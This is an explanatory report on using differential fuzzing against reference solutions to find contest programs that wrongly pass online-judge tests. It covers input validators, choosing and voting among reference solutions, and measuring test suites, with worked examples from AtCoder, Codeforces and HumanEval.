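# Differential fuzzing against reference solutions to expose wrongly accepted programs

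## What differential fuzzing of accepted programs does

Differential fuzzing tests software without a prepared list of correct answers. The tester automatically generates many inputs, runs two or more programs that should behave identically on each input, and examines every input on which the outputs differ. *WFDB-x* (2026), which documents a software package rewritten in seven programming languages, describes a typical case in which a fuzzer generated random data records, ran the original C programs and the new versions on each record, and compared the results.

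An audit of accepted programs uses the technique more narrowly, to find programs that are wrong even though they passed a test suite. Most of these programs come from programming contests, where contestants submit solutions to an online judge, a website that runs each one against hidden tests and marks it "accepted" if it passes them all. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* that datasets and benchmarks for code-writing language models rely on these verdicts to decide which solutions are correct, and that developers also train such models on a reward computed from test results. A wrong program that passes the tests is therefore labeled correct.

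In this report, the program under audit is called the *candidate*. The auditor compares it with a *reference solution*, a program trusted to give the correct output. A *valid input* satisfies every constraint in the problem statement. A *wrongly accepted program* is a candidate that passes the test suite but gives a wrong result on at least one valid input. Other names for such programs in the literature include "buggy plausible programs" and "accepted-but-buggy submissions".

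### How a wrong program passes

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, give an example small enough to check by hand. It comes from a beginners' task on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. A haiku has three phrases of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Given three phrase lengths A, B and C, each between 1 and 10, a program must print YES if some ordering of the phrases makes a haiku and NO otherwise. In other words, it must decide whether the three integers are a permutation of (5, 5, 7). A correct program sorts them and compares:

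```python
L = sorted(map(int, input().split()))
print('YES' if L == [5, 5, 7] else 'NO')
```

The wrong program, which Liu and colleagues took from an online judge, only checks that the integers sum to 17. (Their figure calls a `sum` method that Python lists do not have; the built-in function does the same job.)

```python
L = list(map(int, input().split()))
print('YES' if sum(L) == 17 else 'NO')
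```

The existing suite in the example has four tests: 5 7 7, 5 5 7, 5 6 7 and 7 5 5. Their sums are 19, 17, 18 and 17, so the wrong program prints NO, YES, NO and YES, all of which are correct. The two sample inputs published with the task, 5 5 7 and 7 7 5, don't expose the error either. The input 5 4 8 does, because it sums to 17 and the program prints YES when the correct answer is NO.

Every NO test in the suite happens to have a sum other than 17. To reject this program, a suite needs at least one triple that sums to 17 but is not a permutation of (5, 5, 7), and only 72 of the 1,000 valid inputs qualify. Code coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program, does not reveal this gap, because the first test executes both lines. *Who Judges the Judge* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2023) studied wrongly accepted programs from an online judge and found that the tests had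 executed every line in 88.2% of them.

Programs that are too slow can also pass the official tests. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a submission to the USA Computing Olympiad that scored full marks on them. The problem concerns cows playing a variant of rock, paper, scissors. After the main calculation, the program ran a leftover loop c² times for each group of c cows with the same strategy. The paper's judging agent, ARBITER, built an input that put all 200,000 cows in one group. Every game is then a tie, so the right answer is zero, but the program needs 4 × 10¹⁰ loop iterations and runs out of time.

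### The formal statement

Let D be the set of valid inputs, and let f be the specification: the function that assigns to each x in D its correct output f(x). A test suite T is a finite set of inputs from D, each stored with its expected output. A candidate P passes the suite when

P(x) = f(x) for every x in T.

P is a wrongly accepted program when it passes the suite and there is also some x in D with

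P(x) ≠ f(x).

Any such x must lie outside T. Liu and colleagues define the problem in much the same terms.

Usually f exists only as a prose description, which can't be run on new inputs. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, use the term "test oracle problem" for the general challenge of distinguishing correct from incorrect output. An auditor therefore uses a reference solution R in place of f and searches D for inputs x where P(x) ≠ R(x).

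Suppose that each valid input x has exactly one correct output, f(x). If the candidate's output P(x) differs from the reference's output R(x), at least one of the two programs is wrong on x, but the comparison alone does not show which. If only the reference is wrong, the mismatch is a false alarm. If P(x) and R(x) agree, either both are right or both programs have produced the same wrong output, which can easily happen when two programmers misread the same sentence of the problem statement. The comparison then misses the candidate's error.

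Crashes fit the definition, since a crash is never the correct output. Slowness is more contentious. Xie and colleagues exclude time-limit failures from all their claims about bugs because, they argue, whether a slow accepted program is wrong depends on what the problem's author intended, which nobody can now recover. *Beyond the Verdict* counts its cow example as a failure. That seems fair for a program that runs 40 billion iterations, but the more cautious rule looks better for one that exceeds the limit by a tenth of a second on a different machine.

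### The basic loop

An audit repeats the following steps until the time or the budget is gone.

1. Generate. A *generator*, usually a short program that takes a random seed and some size parameters, produces an input x.
2. Validate. A *validator* checks x against every constraint in the problem statement. If x breaks one, discard it.
3. Run both programs. Give x to the candidate and to the reference under the same limits, and record the outputs along with any crash or time-out.
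4. Compare. If the outputs match, go back to step 1. If they differ, x is a *disagreement*.
5. Confirm. Run both programs again to see whether the disagreement recurs, then establish which of them is wrong. If the candidate is at fault, x is a *counterexample*.
6. Store. Keep the counterexample with its correct output and the seed that produced it, and add it to the test suite.

On the haiku task, the generator draws three integers between 1 and 10. Most draws don't sum to 17, so both programs print NO and the loop repeats. Eventually it draws something like 5 4 8, which does sum to 17, and the candidate prints YES while the reference prints NO. A person can easily confirm that NO is correct because none of the three numbers is 7. The stored test then rejects every later submission that makes the same mistake.

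The loop takes little effort because step 5 is rare. Machines do the first four steps, and a person (or a slower, more careful program) looks only at the disagreements. There are few of these because the existing suite would almost certainly have rejected a candidate that was wrong on, say, half its inputs.

### How a disagreement can mislead

A failing test shows an error in the candidate only if the test's input is valid and its expected output is correct. Liu and colleagues state these as separate conditions and count a failure as a false alarm if either is not met.

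An invalid input breaks the first. Given 0 8 9, the haiku candidate prints YES and the reference prints NO, but the problem statement guarantees lengths of at least 1, so this disagreement is not evidence that the candidate is wrong, even though it is. Xie and colleagues mention a more realistic case, a problem that requires a topological sort (an ordering of tasks in which each comes after the ones it depends on) and guarantees that the dependencies contain no cycle. If an input does contain a cycle, no correct ordering exists, and a program may do anything.

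A wrong reference breaks the second condition. Suppose the haiku reference sorted the integers and then compared them with [5, 7, 5]. A sorted list never equals that, so the reference would print NO for 5 5 7, and the candidate would be right to print YES. Mature software has such errors too. In the *WFDB-x* project, all seven new implementations sometimes agreed with one another but differed from the original C programs. In those cases the C code was wrong because it read uninitialized or freed memory or let integers overflow.

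An input may also have more than one correct output. Many problems accept any shortest path or any valid ordering, so the specification assigns to x a set F(x) of acceptable outputs instead of a single f(x). The candidate is wrong only if P(x) lies outside F(x), and P(x) ≠ R(x) does not establish this. Testing it requires a *checker*, a program that reads the input and the candidate's output and judges whether the output is acceptable. Xie and colleagues excluded problems with several answers from their AtCoder audit, which makes their comparisons cleaner but leaves those problems unexamined.

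### Measuring the test suite

A counterexample is evidence against a program and also against the suite that let the program through. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark built from major programming competitions, treats a test suite as a classifier that sorts programs into correct and incorrect, and measures it with two rates:

True-positive rate (TPR) = correct programs that pass ÷ all correct programs

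True-negative rate (TNR) = wrong programs that the suite rejects ÷ all wrong programs

A low TPR means the tests are faulty, for instance because some inputs are invalid or some expected outputs are wrong. A low TNR means the tests miss errors. Differential fuzzing is meant to raise the TNR.

The haiku task makes the arithmetic concrete. Besides the correct program and the sum-to-17 program, Liu and colleagues' diagram of their method includes three more wrong variants. These are the outputs of all five on the four existing tests and on the new one:

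| Program prints YES if | 5 7 7 | 5 5 7 | 5 6 7 | 7 5 5 | New test: 5 4 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorted list is [5, 5, 7] (correct) | NO | YES | NO | YES | NO |
| sum equals 17 | NO | YES | NO | YES | YES |
| sum is at most 17 | NO | YES | NO | YES | YES |
| sum is above 16 | YES | YES | YES | YES | YES |
| sorted list is [5, 7, 5] | NO | NO | NO | NO | NO |

The original four tests pass the one correct program, so the TPR is 100%. They reject two of the four wrong ones, so the TNR is 50%. With the test 5 4 8 added, the suite rejects all four and the TNR rises to 100%.

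That 100% applies only to this pool of programs. A program that prints YES when the sum is 17 and one of the numbers is 7 would pass all five tests and still fail on 7 4 6. *AetherCode* reports 100% on both rates over more than 30,000 human solutions but does not treat that as sufficient. It identifies problems with fewer than 50 known wrong solutions as a concern, and reports that experienced problem-setters audited the tests by hand.

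A test suite's measured true negative rate (TNR) depends on the labels as much as on the pool of programs. Computing it requires knowing which programs are wrong, and if those labels come from the suite's own verdicts, the TNR is 100% by construction.

The share of wrong programs that a test suite accepts (1 − TNR) is easily confused with the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a suite accepts all of 600 correct submissions and rejects 380 of 400 wrong ones. Its TNR is 95%, so it accepts 5% of the wrong programs, but those 20 programs make up 3.2% of the 620 it accepts. Xie and colleagues report the second kind of figure when they say that a single coding agent's tests exposed 589 of 20,375 accepted AtCoder submissions, or 2.9%. The term "false positive" also varies in meaning. *Who Judges the Judge* uses it for a wrong program that the judge accepted, while Liu and colleagues'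 later paper uses it for a test that raises a false alarm.

### From compilers to judged programs

The method comes from compiler testing. An earlier report, *An Effective Test Strategy*, had already compared a program's behaviour with that of a simulation on random test sequences, but the standard account is *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) by McKeeman, who worked on Digital Equipment Corporation's C compilers. His system generated random C programs, ran them through several compilers, and sorted the tests by whether the compiler under test had crashed, looped forever or produced different output from the others. It discarded tests that broke the rules of the C standard. It then automatically shortened the remaining ones, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few, which often took 10,000 or more compilations.

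McKeeman used differential testing to reduce the work of evaluating results. Nobody can work out by hand what a million random programs should print, but a machine can report the few on which compilers differ. He thought the method best suited to software with few known errors, where the team spends effort only when a test finds something, and accepted contest programs fit that description well. However, he had no reference he could trust. He compared against rival compilers, and most of the bugs he found were in them.

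Differential fuzzing also suits programs submitted to online judges, because a popular problem has hundreds of independently written solutions to compare. *Who Judges the Judge* applied random and differential testing to 541,552 accepted solutions and found incorrect ones for 43.4% of 939 problems. *TrickyBugs* (2024) then collected 3,043 wrongly accepted programs in a dataset for research on testing and repair.

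### What the search can prove

One confirmed counterexample proves that a program is wrong, no matter how the input was found or how many other inputs the program handles correctly. Anyone with the program and the problem statement can check the counterexample.

Agreement between the two programs does not prove that the accepted one is correct. Even after a million valid inputs without a disagreement, the program may fail on the next one, or it may share an error with the reference. A better search method cannot fully remove this uncertainty. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that finding an input on which two programs differ is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every pair of programs.

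Because contest problems have bounded inputs, testing can sometimes prove a candidate correct. The haiku task has only 1,000 valid inputs, so an auditor can run them all, and a candidate that matches a correct reference on every one is correct. But few problems are that small. With 200,000 cows and a choice of strategy for each, no computer can test every input in D, so a candidate may still have an error even if the search finds none.

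## Defining which inputs are valid

A counterexample counts only if its input is valid, but problem statements describe valid inputs in prose. A million generated inputs are too many to check by hand, so the auditor turns the description into a validator. For each input it rejects, a good validator also reports the broken rule and the line where it found the fault.

### From the statement to a program

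A statement usually fixes the format of the input, the range of each value, and the structure that the values form together.

An input's format can change the verdict. The haiku task supplies its three integers on one line. Suppose a generator prints 5, 5 and 7 on separate lines instead. A correct Python program that reads only the first line gets the list [5] and prints NO, while a C++ reference that skips line breaks reads all three numbers and prints YES. The comparison then marks the Python program as wrong, even though it is right on every valid input.

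Ranges are easier to translate, but limits on totals are easy to forget. Many contest inputs hold several test cases, and the statement limits the number of cases, or their combined size, as well as the size of each case.

Structure takes more thought. Take a problem whose input is a tree, meaning a connected graph with no cycles. The first line contains n, between 1 and 200,000, and each of the next n − 1 lines contains an edge, given as two vertex numbers. This validator checks everything in that description:

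```
n = read_integer(1, 200000)
read_end_of_line()
for i from 1 to n:
    group[i] = i

repeat n - 1 times:
    u = read_integer(1, n)
    read_single_space()
    v = read_integer(1, n)
    read_end_of_line()
    a = find(u)
    b = find(v)
    if a == b: reject "this edge closes a cycle"
    group[a] = b

read_end_of_file()
accept

find(x):
    while group[x] != x:
        x = group[x]
    return x
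```

Each `read` function rejects the input if it finds anything other than what it expects. At the start every vertex is a group of its own, and `find` returns the representative of a vertex's group. An edge that passes the test joins two separate groups, so the number of groups falls by one. After n − 1 such edges only one group remains, which means that the graph is connected, and no edge has closed a cycle. The same test rejects an edge from a vertex to itself and a repeated edge, without a separate rule for either. (A practical version also shortens the chains that `find` follows, because long ones make it slow on large trees.)

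An input with n = 4 and the edges 1 2, 2 3 and 3 1 has the right number of edges and every value in range, so a validator that checks only format and ranges accepts it. The validator above rejects it at the third edge, because vertices 3 and 1 are already in the same group. Without this rejection, a correct candidate that walks the tree recursively and avoids only the vertex it has just left would circle through 1, 2 and 3 until it ran out of memory and crashed.

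Problem-setters on Codeforces, a large contest site, write validators with a C++ library called testlib, whose functions match this pseudocode almost line for line.

### How an invalid input condemns a correct program

The topological-sort example comes from *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a rebuilt version of CodeContests, a widely used dataset of contest problems. The input is a directed graph in which each edge points from a task to one that depends on it.

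Suppose a topological sorting problem guarantees a graph without cycles, but the fuzzer generates one with the edges 1→2, 2→3 and 3→1. One textbook algorithm repeatedly outputs a vertex with no remaining incoming edges, so it outputs nothing here because every vertex has one. Another explores the graph depth-first, records each vertex after exploring everything reachable from it, and reverses the list at the end. Starting from vertex 1, it prints 1 2 3. Both algorithms are correct on every graph without a cycle, but their outputs differ on this one, so the fuzzer reports whichever program is the candidate as wrong. Using a checker doesn't help, since no ordering satisfies all three edges and both programs would fail.

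The validator for this problem can run the first algorithm on the input graph and accept the graph only if the algorithm outputs every vertex. The algorithm never outputs a vertex on a cycle, so this check rejects any graph with a cycle.

Wang and colleagues ran labeled human submissions from 10,166 problems against the original CodeContests tests and found that, for more than 4,000 of the problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. They attributed this to invalid inputs and missing checkers, but didn't say how much each contributed.

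### False accepts and false rejects

A validator makes a false accept when it passes an invalid input, and a false reject when it refuses a valid one. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated agent that tries to break contest submissions, gives one example of each, both from validators in the CodeContests+ dataset.

The false accept concerned a problem about a social network of up to 2,000 people, with at most 100,000 pairs of friends. The validator allowed about two million pairs, the most that 2,000 people could form. A correct program written for 100,000 pairs might well run out of time on twenty times that number.

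The false reject concerned memory blocks of size 2^b, where b runs from 0 to 29. The validator required b to be at least 1, so it rejected every input containing a block of size 1. Fuzzing therefore could not expose errors in how a candidate handled such blocks.

Xie and colleagues point out that a correct program can be wrongly flagged only if the validator accepts an invalid input, while a validator that is too strict just reduces the number of wrong programs found. An auditor who is unsure whether an input is valid should therefore reject it.

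That rule works well for an audit that reports a minimum number of wrong programs. It works less well when an auditor treats the absence of disagreements as evidence of correctness, because the inputs lost to false rejects tend to be zeros, ones and maximum values, and programs also tend to fail on these. With the memory-block validator, an auditor could run a million inputs without a disagreement and learn nothing about blocks of size 1.

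Wrongly accepting invalid inputs also makes a test suite look better than it is. Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs from the CodeContests+ tests for 1,000 problems, and the true-negative rate fell from 82.18% to 82.08%. Some wrong programs had failed only on invalid inputs, so the original rate counted them as caught even though no valid test exposed them. The drop is tiny, but CodeContests+ contains very few invalid inputs, and the effect could be much larger in a dataset with many more.

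### Why the author should not see the inputs

In the AtCoder audit by Xie and colleagues, a language model wrote each validator from the problem statement alone.

Writing the validator before looking for failures removes the temptation to read the problem statement in whichever way produces a finding. If an accepted program has already failed on an input, and the statement is slightly unclear about whether that input is allowed, whoever writes the validator, human or model, knows which reading would make the failure count. The reference solution is also a bad guide to validity, because it may run without trouble on invalid inputs, as the haiku reference does on 0 8 9, or fail on valid ones that its programmer forgot.

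Keeping the inputs hidden does not prevent a shared misreading. If one model writes both the generator and the validator and omits the condition "the graph is connected" from both, the generator will produce disconnected graphs and the validator will accept them. A contradiction between the two programs is much less dangerous because it shows up immediately. It can leave a problem with no usable inputs, but it doesn't cause a correct program to be marked wrong. Xie and colleagues reproduced the CodeContests+ method, in which a model writes both programs for each problem. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model, the validator rejected the generator's output on 4 of 19 problems. With Claude Opus 4.8, this never happened.

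### Building validators and testing them

The simplest kind of validator is a line of code at the top of a function. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* with EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to existing code benchmarks. They applied it to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, each with a function signature and a short description called a docstring. They wrote assertions such as `assert n > 0` by hand for 83 of the tasks. Programmers call such a condition a precondition, or part of the function's contract. EvalPlus discards any generated input that violates one.

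A person can judge such an assertion in seconds, which is an advantage over a long validator. Deciding what to assert is difficult. The paper describes the filter as removing inputs that violate the precondition "required by the ground-truth implementation", meaning the reference solution. If a reference crashes on an empty list and the docstring doesn't rule out empty lists, an assertion against them would hide a fault in the reference. Several of HumanEval's original references failed on such inputs, and the EvalPlus team rewrote them.

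Writing assertions by hand is practical for 164 tasks but not for the 11,690 problems in CodeContests+. Wang and colleagues instead used a language-model agent that reads each problem statement, lists the constraints and writes a validator with testlib. The system then compiles the validator and runs it on the statement's sample inputs. If the validator crashes or rejects a sample, the agent receives the error and tries again.

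This check catches broken validators and some that are too strict. It can't catch a missing constraint, because a validator without that constraint still accepts every valid sample. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to detect constraints the agent overlooks.

The example validator in their appendix has this problem. It is for a map-coloring task where each input contains at most 35 datasets, and each dataset describes countries as polygons that do not overlap. The validator never counts the datasets, so it would accept an input with more than 35. It checks for overlaps by looking for a corner of one polygon strictly inside another and for borders that cross. Two identical squares in the same position pass both checks, so the validator accepts them as separate countries.

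To find errors like these, someone has to go looking for inputs that the validator should reject. CodeHacker does this automatically, in a loop:

1. A language model reads the constraints and the current validator. It proposes one input that it believes to be invalid, and one that it believes to be valid but awkward, such as a case with N = 1.
2. The system runs the validator on both.
3. If the validator accepts the invalid input or rejects the valid one, the system adds both inputs to the model's instructions and the model writes a new validator.
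4. The loop stops after a set number of consecutive rounds in which neither attack works.

Unlike the sample inputs, the loop tests for both kinds of error. Its weakness is that it relies on the model's labels. If the model wrongly labels an input with N = 1 as invalid, a correct validator will look faulty and the repair will make it worse. Shi and colleagues guard against this in their similar loop for checkers by having a second model review the proposed answers. The published validator loop has no such step, but they manually reviewed every validator that it had changed for their benchmark.

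Xie and colleagues tested their AtCoder validators against the official test inputs. Each validator had to accept every official input for its problem and reject an empty one. If it failed, the audit did not count any program's failure on that problem as occurring on a valid input. Official inputs test a validator much better than the samples in a statement because they include the extreme values that the problem-setter thought of, so they would probably expose a mistake like the one with the memory blocks. However, official tests can be wrong. Wang and colleagues mention an incorrect one in Problem J of the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest. If an official input is invalid, a correct validator will reject it and therefore fail the check.

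Rejecting an empty input proves very little, so the audit also included a harder test. A model from a different family, which had not seen the validators, produced two sets of inputs that they ought to reject:

- 354 malformed inputs for 25 problems, made by damaging official ones. Some had extra values at the end, some stopped too early, and some had text in place of numbers.
- 62 well-formed but invalid inputs for 18 problems. Examples include a permutation with a repeated value, a tree with a cycle, and a graph that should have been connected but wasn't.

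The validators accepted none of the invalid inputs. The 62 well-formed ones are more informative, since parsing alone exposes most malformed inputs. Even if these 62 were a random sample of well-formed invalid inputs, zero errors would be compatible with a false-accept rate of up to about 4.7%, at 95% confidence. They were not random, because a model selected which rules to break and could not break a rule it had missed. One of the researchers also compared every validator with its problem statement and found no missing constraints. This check covers more than the 62 inputs do, but only one person did it, and that person already knew the results.

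### How often inputs are invalid

Early language models were poor at writing valid inputs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to write inputs directly from the stated constraints, and 40.1% were invalid on average (*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs*). The model could produce a pair of integers but might fail on, say, a square matrix in which every row increases. That figure is now dated, and later systems mostly have the model write an input generator instead.

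People also write invalid inputs. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects records of 1,002,339 hacking attempts on Codeforces. The site rejected 15.4% of them because the input was invalid.

CodeContests, whose tests mostly come from randomly altering existing inputs, does worse than the human hackers. Wang and colleagues ran their validators on its 1.18 million generated tests, and only 0.79 million (67.1%) passed. They report 100% for CodeContests+, but that result was guaranteed because they had kept only the inputs that the same validators accepted. Shi and colleagues tested the CodeContests+ inputs for 2,000 problems with their own validators, and 99.66% passed, which suggests that the claim was nearly right.

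| Inputs | Share invalid | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT writing inputs directly | 40.1% | Liu and colleagues, 2024 |
| CodeContests, all generated tests | 32.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| CodeContests, 2,000 problems | 28.6% | Shi and colleagues |
| TACO, a dataset with model-written inputs | 18.2% | Shi and colleagues |
| Human hacking attempts on Codeforces | 15.4% | Hort and Moonen |
| HardTests, a more recent synthetic dataset | 2.7% | Shi and colleagues |
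| Five coding agents on AtCoder problems | 0.08% to 3.79% | Xie and colleagues |
| CodeContests+ | 0.3% | Shi and colleagues |

These rates come from different problems and different validators, so small differences between rows mean little. Each rate also leaves out the invalid inputs that its validator wrongly accepted.

Even a low rate of invalid inputs can produce many unsupported findings. The agents in the bottom half of the table produced at most 3.79% invalid inputs, yet Xie and colleagues had to drop 1,094 accepted submissions from their findings because every input against them was invalid, leaving 906 that they confirmed as wrong. Without validators, more than half of their findings would have rested entirely on invalid inputs. The likely reason is that each input runs against up to 200 accepted submissions to the same problem, so a single invalid one can make many programs fail.

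Some of those 1,094 programs may really be wrong. The team didn't generate new inputs to find out, which is one reason to read 906 as a minimum.

### When no validator can decide

Some constraints are clear but very slow to check. For example, a statement might guarantee that a graph has a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every vertex exactly once. No known algorithm can quickly decide whether an arbitrary large graph has one. Instead, the generator can choose a path first, build the rest of the graph around it, and pass the path to the validator along with the graph. The validator then only has to check the given path, which is easy. Shi and colleagues report that experts had to write or repair the validator or checker by hand in fewer than 5% of cases, mainly on the harder problems.

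An ambiguous statement is worse, because more computing time can't resolve it. Liu and colleagues complain in the EvalPlus paper that docstrings in code benchmarks often fail to say which inputs a function should expect, such as only positive integers. Contest statements are usually more careful, but they also have gaps. For example, "a graph with n vertices and m edges" may or may not allow an edge from a vertex to itself. The programmer who writes the validator has to pick one reading, and in the code that choice looks as authoritative as the limits on n.

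Wang and colleagues dropped problems with missing ranges or unclear requirements from their dataset. That is sensible when assembling training data, where losing a few problems does little harm. An auditor asked about one particular problem can't drop it, but the official inputs may help. If one of them contains an edge from a vertex to itself, the problem-setter evidently allowed such edges. If none does, the setter may have forbidden them or may simply not have thought of them. Xie and colleagues concede that such ambiguity can remain even when a validator passes all their checks.

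If doubt remains, the cautious choice is to accept only inputs that are valid under every plausible reading of the problem statement. For the graph problem, that means excluding edges from a vertex to itself. The auditor will miss any errors that only those edges would expose, but nobody can dismiss a counterexample by reading the statement differently.

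## Choosing reference solutions and checking that they are right

After the validator accepts an input, the auditor needs the correct output for it. Auditors choose among five kinds of reference solution to produce that output.

| Reference | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The problem author's solution | None, if it is public | Often private, and sometimes wrong |
| One accepted solution | Almost none | May share the candidate's error |
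| A consensus of several accepted solutions | A few more runs per input | Wrong when most of the programs make the same mistake |
| A slow brute-force program | Some writing and a lot of running time | Handles only small inputs, and may misread the statement |
| A formally verified program | Expert time for a specification and a proof | Impractical for many problems, and only as good as the specification |

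### The author's solution

Contest sites usually keep the author's solution private, while code benchmarks such as HumanEval tend to publish theirs. For EvalPlus, Liu and colleagues wrote a second solution for every HumanEval task and compared the two on generated inputs. They found 18 defects in the original solutions, affecting 11% of the tasks. Ten solutions had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

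One of the ten with faulty logic is `valid_date`, which decides whether a date in month-day-year form is valid. For the months with 30 days, it relies on this condition to reject impossible dates:

```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

The condition should reject day 31 only in April, June, September and November. But in Python `and` binds more tightly than `or`, so it means

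```python
(month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1) or day > 30
```

For the date 12-31-1999, the part in parentheses is false because December is not in the list. But 31 is greater than 30, so the whole condition is true and the function returns False. It does the same for the 31st of every month that has one. The fix is to put parentheses around `day < 1 or day > 30` and to make the same change in the function's check for months with 31 days.

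None of HumanEval's tests exposed this error. Seven of the 365 dates in an ordinary year fall on a 31st, so an auditor drawing valid dates at random would hit one after about 52 draws. On that date, every correct candidate would disagree with the reference, while a candidate with the same missing parentheses would agree with it. If many candidates disagree with the reference on one input but agree with one another, the auditor should check the reference first.

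Writing a second solution exposes only the defects that the two versions don't share, but one extra program per task still exposed a fault in about one reference in nine.

### Accepted solutions

Most contest problems have many accepted solutions, even when the problem author's solution is private. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that produced the HardTests dataset. The team gathered problems from 13 contest platforms and had at least one solution they could treat as correct for 68% of them.

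An accepted solution may itself be wrong. Xie and colleagues confirmed that 906 of the accepted AtCoder submissions they audited, or 4.4%, were wrong, so a reference picked at random from that pool would be wrong at least that often. It would also have passed the same official tests as the candidate, so any errors left in the two programs affect inputs that those tests missed, which makes the programs more likely to fail on the same inputs.

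Xie and colleagues measured how many references an audit needs by taking the 589 wrong programs that one agent's tests had exposed and judging them again with fewer references. One reference caught 92.5% of them and missed about 44. Three references caught them all, as did five and eight. The missed programs had all printed wrong outputs rather than crashed, because a crash can be detected without a reference.

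These percentages show how many real errors a smaller group would miss, but not how many correct programs it would wrongly flag, because the team removed the false alarms it knew of before making the comparison.

An auditor with several references also needs a rule for combining their outputs. For the AtCoder problems, Xie and colleagues used eight references per problem, all with clearly different source code, and took the majority output as correct. For a set of recent Codeforces problems, they used three references and kept an input only if at least two ran successfully and all the successful runs gave the same output. This stricter rule produces fewer wrong expected outputs, but it discards inputs on which accepted programs disagree, and those inputs are among the most likely to expose an error. If the input is small enough, a brute-force program can determine the correct output instead.

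He et al. collect up to eight human solutions per problem and look for two that give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs. This excludes badly broken programs but offers little protection against subtle errors. A program that fails on one input in a hundred easily meets the threshold when paired with a correct one, and so do two programs that fail on the same input.

### When a majority vote works

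Suppose each of n references has probability p of giving a wrong output on a particular input, independently of the others. For odd n, the probability that more than half of them are wrong is

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k references from n. For three references this comes to 3p²(1 − p) + p³. (The wrong programs must also agree on the same wrong output to win the vote, so the formula somewhat overstates the risk.)

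| Number of references | Majority wrong if p = 5% | Majority wrong if p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 68% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 71% |

Each extra pair of references cuts the risk to roughly a sixth at p = 5%, but increases it at p = 60%. Values as high as 60% can occur when most programmers misread the same sentence of a problem statement. Their programs may be correct on nearly every input but mostly wrong on the few where that sentence matters. A low average error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a vote is reliable on the inputs an auditor cares about.

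The wrong AtCoder programs were spread very unevenly across problems. Xie and colleagues grouped the 589 wrong programs by source code similarity, which gave 578 groups, and a single problem accounted for 15.2% of the groups. That is about 88 distinct wrong programs from a sample of at most 200 for that problem, so at least 44% of the sampled solutions were wrong. If all 88 gave the same wrong output on some input, at least two of three references drawn at random from the 200 would return that output about 41% of the time.

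The classic test of the independence assumption is a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by running several independently written versions and having them vote on the output. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification, which described a simplified missile-defense decision. Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. They then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the outputs with those of a separately written reference.

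Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if their errors had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. The students had worked separately but still made mistakes on the same parts of the task. Accepted contest solutions resemble these programs, since they too come from different people and have passed an acceptance test.

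### When the consensus was wrong

The AtCoder audit ran into this problem. Its first pass produced 729 repeatable accusations. To check the references, Xie and colleagues ran a sample of 80 accepted submissions to the same problem on the input behind each accusation. In 125 cases, most of the sample agreed with the accused program rather than the eight references, so they withdrew those accusations.

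One problem, abc164_e, accounted for 123 of those 125 accusations. The team rechecked all 123 with the full pool of 200 accepted submissions and got the same result. The eight references had clearly different source code, so copying doesn't explain the mistake.

An unlucky choice of references might explain the 123 accusations. Suppose the 123 accused programs all gave one output and the remaining 77 gave another. Eight programs drawn at random from the 200 would include five or more of the 77 about 15% of the time. Whenever accepted solutions split this evenly, most of the eight references can easily come from the smaller group.

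A majority of 200 can also be wrong. If it was wrong here, the audit passed up to 123 programs that should have failed, and its count, which is only a minimum, is too low.

Programs written by language models can also outvote a correct answer. For 1,795 inputs to the recent Codeforces problems, Xie and colleagues compared the human references' output with the outputs of a panel of model-written programs that had passed the sample tests. On 15 of these inputs, another output received more of the panel's votes than the human answer did. The team concluded that the human references were right every time and that several model-written programs had made the same mistake.

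Thirteen of the 15 cases came from a single problem, and brute-force programs confirmed the human answer on all of them. The other two inputs were too large for brute force, so the team relied on three human solutions that agreed with each other and had passed the full Codeforces tests. Their answers are probably right, but this is weaker evidence, because an audit is meant to find errors that such tests miss.

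### Brute force as a tiebreaker

A brute-force program follows the definition in the problem statement as literally as possible and ignores speed. AtCoder's abc161_f is a good example. Given N, choose an integer K from 2 to N. While N is at least K, divide N by K if the division is exact, and otherwise subtract K from N. The task is to count the values of K for which the process ends at 1. N can be as large as 10¹², so a fast solution needs some number theory. The slow one simply tries every K:

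```python
n = int(input())
count = 0
for k in range(2, n + 1):
    m = n
    while m >= k:
        if m % k == 0:
            m = m // k
        else:
            m = m - k
    if m == 1:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

For N = 3, the correct answer is 2, because K = 2 gives 3 − 2 = 1 and K = 3 gives 3 ÷ 3 = 1. Xie and colleagues found an accepted submission that prints 3. It uses the divisors of N and N − 1 and counts a value that the problem statement excludes.

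The brute-force program contains no number theory, so it can't share a mistake in someone's number theory. Its output is therefore better evidence of the right answer than another fast solution's. But it is only practical for small inputs because it has to try every K, which is easy for N = 1,000 and impractical for N = 10¹². The limit is even lower for problems that require trying every ordering, since ten items already have more than 3.6 million orderings.

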